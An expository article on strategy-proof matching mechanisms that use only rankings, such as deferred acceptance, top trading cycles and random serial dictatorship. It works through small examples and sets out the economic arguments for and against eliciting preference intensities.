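# Strategy-proof matching mechanisms that ask only for rankings

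## How places are assigned without prices

A matching market assigns people indivisible places, objects or partners without using prices to decide who gets what. This is how many cities fill public schools, universities fill dormitories, and American hospitals fill training posts for new doctors. The organiser needs a mechanism, a fixed rule that turns participants' reports into an assignment or a lottery over assignments.

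Many of the mechanisms that economists recommend use ordinal reports, in which each participant ranks the options from best to worst without stating how much better one is than another. These mechanisms are also strategy-proof, meaning that a truthful ranking is at least as good for each participant as any other report, whatever the others report. This spares families and students much guesswork, but the organiser never learns how strongly they prefer one option to another.

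### People, objects and capacities

The basic model comes from Hylland and Zeckhauser's *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions* (1979). It has a set of people and a set of objects, each with a capacity, such as two for a shared room or ninety for a school. The capacities add up to the number of people, and each person gets exactly one place. People care only about their own place. Their preferences are private, so the organiser has to ask for them, and people may well answer falsely if they see an advantage in it. If the organiser already knew everyone's preferences, a standard optimisation routine would find a good assignment.

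Nobody pays for a place under these mechanisms. Hylland and Zeckhauser assumed this but conceded that some readers would dispute it, since letting well-off students buy their way into better dormitories might benefit everyone. *Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms* (Budish, Che and colleagues, 2013) gives two common reasons for the rule: moral objections to putting a price on things such as human organs, and the worry that prices favour the wealthiest over the most deserving. For schools, raising tuition until demand matched the number of seats would defeat the purpose of free public education.

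In one-sided assignment, such as allocating dormitory rooms to students, only the people being assigned have preferences. In two-sided matching, such as placing doctors in hospitals, each side ranks the other, so the welfare of both sides counts and either side may have reason to misreport.

School choice falls between the two. School districts give some students priority at some schools, for instance because a sibling already attends, the family lives within walking distance, or the child needs a bilingual programme. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez's *School Choice* (2003), which opened the subject to economic design, treats these priorities as rules imposed by law and policy, not as the schools' preferences. In the model, schools are objects for students to consume, and only the students' welfare counts. But a priority order has the same mathematical form as a preference order, so algorithms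 from two-sided matching work for schools too.

### What a utility adds to a ranking

If a student ranks three schools a, b, c, the ranking shows which of any two the student would choose, but not whether the student would choose b for certain over a gamble between a and c. That choice depends on the odds and on how much the student values b relative to a and c.

A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, or cardinal utility, attaches a number to each option so that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected value. For a student who ranks a above b above c, the numbers depend on which gamble between a and c the student finds exactly as good as b. Suppose one student is indifferent between b and a gamble that gives a with probability 1/4 and c otherwise. Then b lies a quarter of the way from c to a, and (4, 1, 0) represents the student's preferences. Another student who submits the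 same ranking might insist on a 2/3 chance of a before giving up b, which gives (3, 2, 0).

The zero point and unit of each student's numbers are arbitrary. Only ratios of differences have meaning, so (8, 2, 0) and (104, 101, 100) describe the first student equally well. Comparing one person's 4 with another's 3 therefore requires a further convention, such as scaling everyone's numbers to the same total. A claim that everyone is better off requires no such convention, because it involves no comparison between people.

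### A lottery as a table of probabilities

When two people want the same indivisible thing and payment isn't allowed, any fixed choice between them favours one for no good reason. A lottery gives them an equal chance, though only one can get it. Organisers use lotteries to allot school seats, offices, parking spaces and jury duty, and the US government uses one to allot 50,000 permanent residency visas a year.

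A table can represent such a lottery, with a row for each person, a column for each object, and entries giving the chance that each person gets each object. Every row adds up to 1 because everyone gets exactly one place, and every column adds up to the object's capacity.

Such a table gives each person's chances but not a way to draw everyone's places together. If three students each drew separately among three single seats with equal chances, all three would get different seats only 6 times in 27. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem shows how to turn the table into a lottery over complete assignments. The non-zero entries always contain at least one complete assignment, so the organiser can give that assignment a weight equal to its smallest entry, subtract the weight from each of its entries, and repeat on the remainder until nothing is left. The weights add up to 1, and drawing one assignment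 with its weight as its probability gives every person exactly the chances in the table.

A school with two seats counts as two identical columns. Budish and colleagues work through a table for four students and three schools, one of them with two seats, and break it down into three definite assignments with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A designer can therefore work only with each person's chances and leave the lottery draw for later.

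### Five procedures on one small market

Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez borrow from the economist Alvin Roth a market of three students and three schools with one seat each. It is small enough to run by hand. With names in place of the symbols, it looks like this:

| Student | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Ana | South, North, East |
| Ben | North, South, East |
| Cleo | North, South, East |

| School | Priority order |
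|---|---|
| North | Ana, Cleo, Ben |
| South | Ben, Ana, Cleo |
| East | Ben, Ana, Cleo |

**Serial dictatorship** ignores the priorities. Students go in a fixed order, and each takes the remaining seat they rank highest. If the order is Cleo, Ben, Ana, then Cleo takes North, Ben takes South and Ana gets East.

**Random serial dictatorship (RSD)** draws the order at random, with every order equally likely. Across the six orders, Ana gets South in four and East in two. Ben and Cleo each get North in three, South in one and East in two. According to Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, universities use this method almost exclusively for student housing.

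In **deferred acceptance (DA)**, which here always means the version where students apply, every acceptance is provisional until the end. Ana applies to South, and Ben and Cleo apply to North. Cleo has the higher priority at North, so she holds the seat for now and Ben moves on to South, where he displaces Ana. Ana then applies to North and displaces Cleo. Cleo applies to South, loses to Ben, and ends at East, leaving Ana at North and Ben at South. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published the algorithm in 1962. According to *Matching, Allocation, and Exchange of Discrete Resources* (Sönmez and Ünver, 2009), Roth showed in 1984 that the American clearing house for medical residents had been using the same algorithm, discovered independently, since the 1950s.

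**Immediate acceptance (IA)**, also called the Boston mechanism, starts from the same applications but makes each acceptance final at once. In the first round Ana gets South and Cleo gets North. Ben then finds South full, although he had the highest priority there, and goes to East. He would have got South if he had ranked it first, so the rule is not strategy-proof. Harvard College adopted a rule of this kind for its residential houses in 1977, and Hylland and Zeckhauser report that administrators believed many students were gaming it.

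**Top trading cycles (TTC)** lets students trade their priorities. An arrow runs from each student to the school she or he likes best, and from each school to the student with the highest priority there. Some of the arrows must form a closed loop. In the example, the loop runs from Ana to South, South to Ben, Ben to North, and North back to Ana. Everyone in the loop gets the school at the end of his or her arrow and leaves, and the procedure repeats with whoever remains. Ana gets South, Ben gets North, and Cleo then gets East. Gale devised the method for a market in which people swap houses they already own. It has had little use in schools. The New Orleans Recovery School District, the first district to adopt it according to *Minimizing Justified Envy in School Choice* (Abdulkadiroglu, Che and colleagues, 2017), began in 2012 and switched to DA after a year.

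| Procedure | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship (Cleo, Ben, Ana) | East | South | North |
| RSD | South 2/3, East 1/3 | North 1/2, South 1/6, East 1/3 | North 1/2, South 1/6, East 1/3 |
| DA | North | South | East |
| IA, truthful rankings | South | East | North |
| TTC | South | North | East |

The procedures disagree even on a market this small. Much of the disagreement comes from the schools' priorities, and it shrinks when there are none. If all schools use one order from a single lottery, then under DA the student at the top never loses a seat she applies for, the next student can lose one only to her, and so on. The outcome is the serial dictatorship for that order, and with a random order it is RSD. TTC gives the same result, because at each step every school points to the highest-ranked remaining student, who takes her favourite remaining school.

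### Efficiency and fairness

An assignment is Pareto efficient if no other assignment makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The DA result above is not Pareto efficient, because Ana is at North and wants South, Ben is at South and wants North, and a swap would leave Cleo where she is. DA does not allow the swap because Cleo has higher priority than Ben at North, and DA never gives a student a seat over a higher-priority student who wants it.

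Serial dictatorship always produces a Pareto-efficient assignment. The student who chooses first gets her favourite seat, so any change that does her no harm must leave her in it. The same is then true of the second student among the remaining seats, and of everyone after that. A similar argument, applied to one loop at a time, shows that TTC is also efficient. IA is efficient if people rank truthfully, but its rules give them an incentive not to.

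Pareto efficiency does not guarantee fairness. A fixed serial dictatorship is Pareto efficient, yet when Ben and Cleo submit identical rankings, Cleo gets the better school just because her name comes earlier on a list. Equal treatment of equals rules this out by requiring that participants who submit the same report receive the same chances. RSD satisfies this requirement, as the identical entries for Ben and Cleo in the table show.

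Envy-freeness is a stronger requirement, under which nobody prefers another participant's chances to their own, even when their reports differ. RSD does not always achieve this. If only Cleo's ranking changes, to North, East, South, Ben's chances stay at 1/2 for North, 1/6 for South and 1/3 for East, while Ana's become 5/6 for South and 1/6 for East. Ben would then prefer Ana's lottery to his own if his value for South is more than three quarters of the way from his value for East to his value for North.

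All of this is about students' chances before the draw. If three students want the same seat, two of them will envy the third under any procedure once they know their places.

### Three students who agree on the ranking

Priorities and differences in taste drop out of the next example, which leaves only strength of preference. There are three schools a, b and c with one seat each and no priorities. Three students all rank them a, b, c. Their utilities, in the version that Che, Grenet and He (2025), in *Allocating Students to Schools*, use, are as follows:

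| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Student 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Student 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

If every student has an equal chance at every school, students 1 and 2 each expect (4 + 1 + 0)/3 = 5/3, and student 3 expects (3 + 2 + 0)/3 = 5/3.

Now student 3 gets b for certain, and a coin toss decides which of students 1 and 2 gets a and which gets c. Student 3 gets a value of 2. Students 1 and 2 each have an even chance of 4 or 0, so their expected value is also 2. All three are better off than before.

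| Chances of (a, b, c) | Equal chances | Better allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| Student 2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| Student 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Expected utility of each | 5/3 | 2 |

All three students gain by trading probabilities. Students 1 and 2 each give up a one-third chance of b, worth 1/3, for an extra one-sixth chance of a, worth 2/3, and an extra one-sixth chance of c, worth nothing. Student 3 gives up a one-third chance of a, worth 1, and a one-third chance of c, worth nothing, for an extra two-thirds chance of b, worth 4/3. Each student gains 1/3. The trade benefits everyone because students 1 and 2 are willing to risk the worst school for a better chance at the best one, while student 3 prefers less risk.

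When the students' rankings are identical, any change to the final assignment that helps one student must hurt another, so all six possible assignments are Pareto efficient. The possible improvement appears only when the lotteries are compared before the draw. Economists distinguish ex ante efficiency, judged before the draw, from ex post efficiency, judged after it.

Suppose a mechanism uses only rankings, fills every seat and treats equals equally, and the three students rank truthfully. Their reports are identical, so their rows in the probability table must be identical too. Each column adds up to 1, so every entry must be 1/3. RSD gives this allocation, and so do DA and TTC when a fair lottery replaces priorities. Reaching the better allocation requires a further signal from student 3. Under IA, she can send one by ranking b first, contrary to her true ranking, and some newer designs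 let each student send one by naming a target school. Hylland and Zeckhauser's pseudo-market, in which people spend artificial money on probability shares, uses the utilities themselves.

Hylland and Zeckhauser used an earlier, starker version of this example, with utilities of (100, 10, 0) for two people and (100, 80, 0) for the third. Equal chances give them expected utilities of 36⅔, 36⅔ and 60, and the better allocation raises these to 50, 50 and 80. Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda (2009), in *Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice*, applied the idea to schools, using the numbers in the present example divided by five.

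The students' loss depends on how much their intensities differ. If all three had utilities of (4, 1, 0), every assignment would produce a total of 5, and no lottery could give all of them more than 5/3. Complete agreement on the ranking is also an extreme case, but real families' rankings partly agree. In Boston's 2007–08 data for ninth grade, Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues counted 8 schools out of 26 with more first-choice applicants than seats. When they drew each student's first choice at random instead, the average was about 22 schools. Demand in Boston was concentrated on a few schools, and when many applicants want the same seats and few have priority, a lottery decides who gets in without regard to intensity.

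## What strategy-proofness requires

A mechanism is strategy-proof if reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy for every participant, meaning that it serves her at least as well as any other report, whatever the others report.

Requiring truth to be a student's best reply only when everyone else is truthful would be a weaker condition. In the market of Ana, Ben and Cleo, Ana likes South best and the other two like North best. Under immediate acceptance (IA), if all three rank truthfully, Ana gets South, so truth is her best reply. But if Ben, who has the highest priority at South, ranks it first, he takes the seat, Cleo takes North in the same round, and Ana's truthful list leaves her at East. She would have got North, where she has the highest priority, by ranking it first. Her best report under IA therefore depends on what she expects Ben to do, whereas under a strategy-proof mechanism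 truth would be a best reply whatever he did.

### A menu the student cannot change

Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, define a student's menu as the set of schools she could get by submitting some ranking, with everyone else's reports held fixed. Peter Hammond proved in 1979 that a mechanism without lotteries is strategy-proof exactly when each participant always gets her favourite item from her menu. If the mechanism is strategy-proof, her truthful report must get her an item she likes at least as much as any other on the menu, because some report would get her each of the others. Conversely, if she always gets her favourite, a false report can only get her an item from the same menu, and she likes none of those better.

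In a serial dictatorship, a student's menu is whatever seats remain when her turn comes. Under top trading cycles (TTC), the organiser can first clear every loop that does not involve her, and her menu is the schools that remain. Under deferred acceptance (DA), the organiser can leave her out and run DA in reverse, with the schools making the offers. When each school has one seat, her menu is then every school that is still empty or that gives her priority over the student it holds.

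For Ben, the reversed procedure puts Ana at South and Cleo at North and leaves East empty. Ben has priority over Ana at South but not over Cleo at North, so his menu is South and East, and DA gives him South. Under TTC, no loop can form without him, so his menu contains all three schools and he gets North. IA fails the test because, when the others are truthful, Ben can reach South or East, but his truthful list gets him East, the worse of the two.

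The TTC construction only postpones one student's loop. The order in which loops clear does not affect the result, so the construction proves that ordinary TTC is strategy-proof. Gonczarowski and colleagues show that no such small rearrangement works for DA. A student who follows DA's usual sequence of applications and rejections will not easily see why she should rank truthfully.

### Reports that lead to lotteries

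When a mechanism uses a lottery, a report brings a set of chances instead of a school, and a ranking alone doesn't always settle which chances are better. Number the schools 1 to m in the student's true order, with utilities u₁ > u₂ > … > uₘ. Let Pₖ be her chance of getting one of her top k schools if she reports truthfully, and Qₖ the same chance under some other report. The truthful lottery stochastically dominates the other if

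Pₖ ≥ Qₖ for every k.

A random mechanism that uses rankings is strategy-proof if, whatever the others report, the lottery an agent gets from reporting truthfully dominates the lottery from any other report. Basteck and Ehlers (2026) note in *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment* that this is equivalent to truthful reporting maximising the agent's expected utility for every utility function consistent with their ranking.

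To see why, think of utility as a staircase. The student is sure of at least uₘ, and she climbs the step from uₖ₊₁ to uₖ whenever she gets one of her top k schools. Her expected utility from the truthful report is therefore

uₘ + (u₁ − u₂)P₁ + (u₂ − u₃)P₂ + … + (uₘ₋₁ − uₘ)Pₘ₋₁,

and her gain from telling the truth is the sum of the terms (uₖ − uₖ₊₁)(Pₖ − Qₖ). Every step is positive. If Pₖ ≥ Qₖ for every k, the sum cannot be negative, however large or small the steps are. If instead Pₖ < Qₖ for some k, consider a student for whom the step at that k is 1 and every other step is tiny. She regards her top k schools as nearly equal and all the others as much worse. Her sum is close to Pₖ − Qₖ, which is negative, so she gains by misreporting.

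Random serial dictatorship (RSD) meets this requirement. In any order of students, a student who reports truthfully gets her favourite among the remaining seats. So in every order where a false report would get her one of her top k schools, the truthful report does too. Pₖ and Qₖ are the shares of orders in which the truthful and false reports, respectively, get her one of those schools, so Pₖ ≥ Qₖ. This argument relies on the reports not affecting how the order is drawn.

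The probabilistic serial mechanism (PS), which Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin proposed in 2001, does not pass. Each participant "eats" probability shares of her best remaining object at the same speed as everyone else, and the shares she has eaten become her chances. Mennle and Seuken (2014), in *Partial Strategyproofness*, give an example with three single objects. One participant ranks them a, b, c, another b, a, c, and another b, c, a. These are the chances of the one who ranks a first:

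| Her report | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (true) | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| b, a, c | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

If she lies, she joins the others in eating b while no one is eating a, and then shares a with only one of them. Her chance of getting a falls from 3/4 to 1/2, but her chance of getting a or b rises from 3/4 to 5/6, so neither lottery dominates the other. If her utilities for her first, second and third choices are 10, 5 and 0, her expected utility is 7.5 when she tells the truth and about 6.7 when she lies. If her utility for her second choice is 9 instead, lying gives her 8, while the truth still gives 7.5.

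### Checking one swap at a time

With ten schools there are more than 3.6 million possible rankings, and checking every misreport against every other would be hopeless. Fortunately it is enough to look at swaps of two neighbouring schools. Here are Ben's chances under RSD for his true ranking and the two rankings that are one swap away:

| Ben's report | North | South | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, South, East (true) | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
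| South, North, East | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| North, East, South | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

In both cases the swap only moves probability towards the school that Ben has moved up. Mennle and Seuken split this pattern into three conditions:

- **Swap monotonicity:** the student's chance of the school she moves up must rise, unless her chances do not change at all.
- **Upper invariance:** her chances of the schools ranked above the pair stay the same.
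- **Lower invariance:** her chances of the schools ranked below the pair stay the same.

They prove that a mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when it satisfies all three conditions. If two rankings differ only in the order of adjacent schools a and b, strategy-proofness requires each ranking to be the best report for a student who truly holds it. The two rankings have the same top k schools for every k except the one that separates a from b. For each of those k, each report must give at least as high a chance of a top-k school as the other, so the chances are equal. Only the split between a and b can change, and any change must favour the school that moved up.

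Conversely, a student can turn any false ranking into her true one by repeatedly swapping adjacent schools that are in the wrong order. Under the three conditions, each swap either changes nothing or moves probability from a school she likes less to one she likes more. The lottery she gets from her true ranking therefore dominates the one she gets from the false ranking.

PS satisfies swap monotonicity and upper invariance but violates lower invariance. In the example above, swapping a and b lowered the agent's chance of getting c from 1/4 to 1/6.

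### Weaker guarantees

PS does meet a weaker standard, weak strategy-proofness, which requires that no false report produce a different lottery that dominates the one from a truthful report. A participant may still gain by lying, as the one with utilities (10, 9, 0) does, but her ranking alone never guarantees a gain. A rule that gives everyone her reported first choice with probability 1/3 and her second with probability 2/3 fails even this standard, because anyone would do better to switch her top two.

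Weak strategy-proofness gives little guidance to someone filling in a form. Mennle and Seuken propose a graded version of strategy-proofness. If each participant's last choice has utility zero, a mechanism is r-partially strategy-proof when reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy for everyone who values each object at no more than r times any object she ranks above it. Full strategy-proofness is the case r = 1. PS reaches r = 3/4 with three participants and three single objects, and 1/2 with four of each. An organiser could tell participants in the smaller market to be truthful unless two of their choices are nearly equal in value. As the number of copies of each object grows, r approaches 1, and PS becomes strategy-proof in the large, meaning that the possible gain from lying shrinks towards zero.

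A mechanism has some positive r exactly when it satisfies swap monotonicity and upper invariance. This distinguishes two versions of IA when a lottery sets the priorities. The version in which rejected students skip full schools has a positive r, but the ordinary version, in which they can waste rounds applying to full schools, has an r of zero once there are at least four students and four schools with just enough seats for everyone.

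### Stronger guarantees

Strategy-proofness rules out gains by one person acting alone. *Group Obvious Strategy-proofness* (Arribillaga, Massó and Neme, 2025) defines a mechanism as group strategy-proof if no group can misreport together in a way that makes every member better off. DA meets this condition for students, but not the stricter condition that no group can misreport in a way that helps some members and leaves the rest no worse off. With truthful rankings, DA gives Ana North, Ben South and Cleo East. If Cleo instead ranks East first, she still gets East, but Ana gets South and Ben gets North, their favourites. TTC meets the stricter condition. RSD's strategy-proofness does not extend to groups whose members compare lotteries. *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness* (Ben Zaquen and Holzman, 2026) cites a proof by Sophie Bade that group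 strategy-proofness is incompatible with the combination of ex post efficiency and equal treatment of equals, both of which RSD satisfies.

Obvious strategy-proofness concerns how easily participants can see that being truthful is best. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) compares the truthful strategy with any deviation at the point where the two first differ. The truthful strategy is obviously dominant if, from that point on, its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the deviation's best possible outcome. A participant can recognise this without working through each thing the others might do.

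The same assignment rule can pass or fail depending on how the organiser runs it. Suppose Ana is last of three students in a serial dictatorship. If the organiser calls the students one at a time, Ana just picks her favourite remaining seat. If all three submit lists beforehand, her truthful list might get her East, while a list with North first might get her North, depending on what the others submit. Truth-telling is still dominant, because the same seats are left for her whichever list she submits, but Ana has to work that out.

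Some rules are not obviously strategy-proof, however the organiser runs them. Li proved this for TTC with three or more participants. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2018), in *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof*, proved it for every mechanism that always produces a stable matching, one that no student and school would both gain by breaking, with an exception for priorities without cycles. A cycle exists when one school ranks three students and another ranks the last of them above the first. For example, North and South form a cycle because North ranks Ana, Cleo, Ben and South ranks Ben above Ana.

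### Schools and hospitals that misreport

DA is strategy-proof only for the side that applies. Suppose two doctors, Dev and Eva, apply to two hospitals with one post each. Dev prefers City and Eva prefers Valley, while City prefers Eva and Valley prefers Dev. Both doctors apply to their favourites, both hospitals accept, and each hospital ends up with its second choice. If City instead pretends that Dev is unacceptable, Dev applies to Valley, which drops Eva for him. Eva then applies to City, so City gets its first choice by misreporting.

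Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that no stable mechanism is strategy-proof for both sides, so switching to another stable algorithm cannot remove every incentive to misreport. When law and policy fix the priorities, as in the standard model of school choice, schools submit no rankings that they could misreport. When schools or hospitals write their own rankings, only the applicants can be sure that ranking truthfully is their best strategy.

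### Lists that are too short

DA is also no longer strategy-proof for students if they can't list every school they would accept. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo may each name only two schools. If Cleo names her two favourites, North and South, she gets no seat. If she names North and East, she gets East.

No two-school list is always best for Cleo. When Ana and Ben name their true top two, her menu contains only East. If Ben names East first, her menu contains only South when Ana names North first, and only North when Ana names South first. The cap doesn't shrink her menu, but she can only get a school she has named, and any two-school list leaves out one of these three.

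Her best list now depends on her beliefs and on the strength of her preferences. Suppose she expects exactly one school to be open to her: North with probability 0.2, South with probability 0.3 and East with probability 0.5. Going without a school is worth 0 to her. Her expected utility, for two ways of valuing the schools in the same order, is:

| Schools named | North 10, South 6, East 3 | North 10, South 6, East 5 |
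|---|---|---|
| North, South | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| North, East | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| South, East | 3.3 | 4.3 |

If East is worth 3 she should leave it out, and if it is worth 5 she should leave out South.

Capped DA and TTC keep part of the guarantee. Haeringer and Klijn (2008) show in *Constrained School Choice* that a student does at least as well by listing her chosen schools in their true order as in any other order, because the mechanism assigns her the highest-listed school on her menu. A student whose acceptable schools all fit on the list can rank them truthfully. With a cap of one, DA and IA are the same procedure.

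Sirguiado and Xie (2026), in *Credibility in School Choice*, report that more than 80% of centralised systems for primary and secondary schools cap the number of choices a student can list. London allows six schools, and Chicago allows up to twenty programmes for high school. Even a fairly long list can be too short for some students. Haeringer and Klijn cite figures showing that when New York allowed twelve programmes out of about 500, roughly a quarter of students filled every line. Charging students for each school they list has a similar effect, because a student may then leave out a favourite she has little chance of getting.

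## Why designers ask only for rankings

A strategy-proof mechanism could ask students for utilities, or let them choose between two lotteries, and still make honesty the best policy. Most designers ask only for rankings, and they have four arguments for this. People find rankings easier to report. Without lotteries, a strategy-proof mechanism can't use anything in a participant's report beyond the ranking to decide that participant's own place. Rankings stay reliable when people are unsure how strongly they prefer one option to another. And a strategy-proof procedure protects families who don't know how to manipulate the system.

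### Rankings are easier to report

Carroll (2018), in *On mechanisms eliciting ordinal preferences*, traces the usual defence of rankings to an informal appeal to simplicity in *A new solution to the random assignment problem* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2001). It runs roughly like this:

1. People can easily say which of two schools they prefer.
2. Intensities are statements about lotteries, and people find lotteries hard to compare.
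3. A mechanism works well only if people report accurately.
4. So the organiser should ask only for rankings.

The second premise is plausible. A parent may be sure of her first, second and third choices but have no idea whether she would swap a certain place at the second for a 40% chance of the first and a 60% chance of the third. The last step is the weak point. A rough report of intensities still carries some information, so the organiser needs to know how large the errors are and how much harm they do.

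Several business schools do ask students for numbers. A Wharton MBA student wants a whole schedule of courses, and even choosing five courses from 25 gives about 50,000 possible schedules, too many to rank by hand. Under Course Match, which Wharton introduced in 2013, each student instead gives every course a value from 0 to 100 and can adjust the value of pairs that go well or badly together. A computer adds up these values to rank the schedules. It then gives students nearly equal budgets of artificial money and looks for prices at which students' best affordable schedules together roughly fit the available seats.

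Wharton adopted the system after an experiment reported in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (Budish and Kessler, 2022). In it, 132 students had ten minutes to report values for real courses. Each student received one schedule from the new mechanism and one from the artificial-money auction that Wharton then used, and answered questions about which of two schedules she preferred. Budish and Kessler treated these answers as the students' true preferences. The reported values predicted 84% of the answers, and 92% of those where the student felt strongly. Three quarters of the students gave at least one answer that contradicted their reported values.

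The errors were concentrated in comparisons that depended on the numbers students gave their courses as well as their order. If a student's liking for one course doesn't depend on which others she takes, she will prefer her 1st, 3rd, 5th, 7th and 9th favourites to her 2nd, 4th, 6th, 8th and 10th, whatever numbers she gives them. But her choice between the 1st, 2nd, 8th, 9th and 10th and the 3rd to 7th depends on how much better the top two are. Contradictions were 21 percentage points more common in comparisons of this second kind, and the average rate was 16%. Some of these comparisons were closer calls, but the gap was still 15 points after Budish and Kessler allowed for that.

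These mistakes lost students much of what the new mechanism could have given them. Of the students who consistently preferred one of their two schedules, 56 chose the new mechanism's and 42 chose the auction's. Based on the values students had reported, the split would have been 79 to 35. Students still reported well enough for the new mechanism to come out ahead, though only narrowly on this measure.

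The experiment supports the second premise but can't settle the conclusion, because the auction also used numbers and nobody tested a mechanism that used only rankings. The task also differed from the one school choice would require. The computer used course values to rank bundles, and no student had to say how much a chance of getting a course was worth to her.

Better tools may reduce the errors. People can compare two schedules fairly easily but tire of answering dozens of such questions, so Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, have a language model answer for them. The student writes one paragraph about what she wants, the model uses it to answer about 300 comparison questions, and the answers train a neural network that estimates her value for any schedule. In simulations, this gave her a schedule worth 19.3% more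 to her than the one based on her original course values. Answering twenty questions herself raised the value by 14.2%.

The language model chose the right schedule only 72–75% of the time, so the training method had to tolerate many errors. A pilot with a stronger model passed 80%, but the researchers stopped it because it was too expensive. More importantly, the study used no real students. Another language model wrote the paragraphs from utilities that the researchers supplied, and every course had unlimited seats. The simulated students always knew exactly what they wanted, while the simplicity argument rests on doubt that real students do.

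Even if a reporting tool let students describe exactly how strong their preferences are, they could still exaggerate.

### Without lotteries, intensities cannot change one's own place

If a strategy-proof mechanism asks for utilities but uses no lottery, and students are never indifferent between two schools, then a student's place must be the same for every set of utilities she could report with the same ranking, as long as everyone else's reports stay fixed. Suppose instead that Ana would get North by reporting one set of utilities and South by reporting another with the same ranking. She prefers the same school under both sets, say South. Then if the first set were her true utilities, she would do better by reporting the second, so the mechanism would not be strategy-proof.

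Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016) give this proof in a footnote to *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*. The result also follows from the idea of a menu, because Ana's ranking alone determines her favourite item on the menu.

In an election, this proof covers the whole result, because everyone gets the same outcome. In matching, it covers only Ana's own place. Suppose Ana chooses first. If her reported value for her second choice is closer to her value for her first choice than to her value for her last, Ben chooses next, and otherwise Cleo does. This rule is strategy-proof, because Ana gets her favourite school whatever value she reports for her second choice, and Ben and Cleo can't influence the order. But Ana's intensities can still change which schools Ben and Cleo get.

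An organiser seems to have little reason to want such a rule. Ana has no reason to lie about her intensities, but she also has no reason to report them carefully, and they don't show whether Ben or Cleo needs the earlier turn. Ehlers and colleagues exclude rules like this by assuming a condition called non-bossiness, under which a change in someone's reported intensities that leaves her own chances unchanged must leave everyone else's unchanged too.

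Lotteries are a much more serious problem for the argument. The proof relied on Ana's choice between two schools depending only on her ranking, but her choice between two lotteries can also depend on how strong her preferences are. For example, the students with utilities (4, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 0) for schools a, b and c have the same ranking. If each can choose between b for certain and an even chance of a or c, the first prefers the gamble and the second prefers b, and neither has any reason to lie.

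An organiser can even let the lottery vary smoothly with intensity. In an example from Ehlers and colleagues, θ measures how far b lies from c to a in the participant's utilities, and her chances are

- 1/2 − θ²/4 of getting a,
- θ/2 of getting b,
- 1/2 − θ/2 + θ²/4 of getting c.

| True utilities of (a, b, c) | θ | Chance of a | Chance of b | Chance of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 1/4 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
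| (3, 2, 0) | 2/3 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

If her true value is θ and she reports r, her expected utility on a scale from 0 to 1 is 1/2 − r²/4 + θr/2. Telling the truth would give her (θ − r)²/4 more, so any lie lowers her expected utility. A participant who says she cares more about b gets a greater chance of b and a smaller chance of a.

With only two options, there is no intensity to report, because everyone who ranks a above b wants the highest possible chance of a. With three or more, using intensities can help a group if the organiser accepts a weaker standard, under which telling the truth need only be each person's best choice when everyone else is truthful. *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules* (Kim, 2013) shows this for elections in which the options and the voters look alike in advance. It constructs a rule that uses intensities, meets the weaker standard and yields more total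 expected utility than any rule based on rankings.

### When people are unsure of their own intensities

An organiser who wants to maximise total utility has a reason to ask about utilities. Carroll considers an organiser whose aims depend only on rankings, and asks whether she might still need to know about preference intensities to get honest answers.

She might. Carroll's example has one participant, four outcomes and three possible rankings. The organiser accepts these lotteries:

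| True ranking | Acceptable lottery |
|---|---|
| a, d, b, c | a or d, with equal chances |
| b, c, a, d | b or c, with equal chances |
| a, b, c, d | either of the two |

The designer can achieve her aim by letting the participant choose between the two lotteries. Someone with the first ranking will choose the lottery between a and d, someone with the second will choose the lottery between b and c, and the designer is content with either choice from someone with the third.

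Now suppose she may ask only for a ranking. She has to decide in advance which lottery the third ranking gets, and either choice gives some participant a reason to lie. If she picks the lottery over a and d, a participant with utilities (10, 9, 8, 0) for a, b, c and d expects 5 from it. By claiming the second ranking, he gets b or c, which is worth 8.5 to him. If she picks the lottery over b and c, a participant with utilities (10, 2, 1, 0) expects 1.5 and can get 5 by claiming the first ranking.

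Carroll's defence of rankings therefore needs a further assumption, which comes from the simplicity argument. If people are unsure how strongly they prefer one option to another, other people may have information that would help them judge. A father may know that he prefers North to South, but how strongly he prefers it may depend on what another parent has heard about the new head teacher. Economists call such utilities interdependent. The organiser wants a mechanism in which honesty is best for each participant whatever the others know, provided the others are honest too. This standard is called ex post implementation.

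Carroll proves that if there are at least two participants, all have strict preferences over every outcome, and a technical condition holds, a mechanism that asks only for rankings can achieve any aim that some mechanism can achieve under every form of interdependence. The theorem still holds if other people's information can affect a participant's utilities only slightly.

The proof uses small nudges. Suppose a change in one participant's information moves her utilities from u to u + w, without altering her ranking, and moves the lottery over outcomes from M to M′. If u·M stands for the expected utility of M, honesty requires

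u·M ≥ u·M′ and (u + w)·M′ ≥ (u + w)·M.

Adding these gives w·(M′ − M) ≥ 0. So if the nudge w raises her utility for a and lowers her utility for b by the same amount, her chance of getting a minus her chance of getting b cannot fall.

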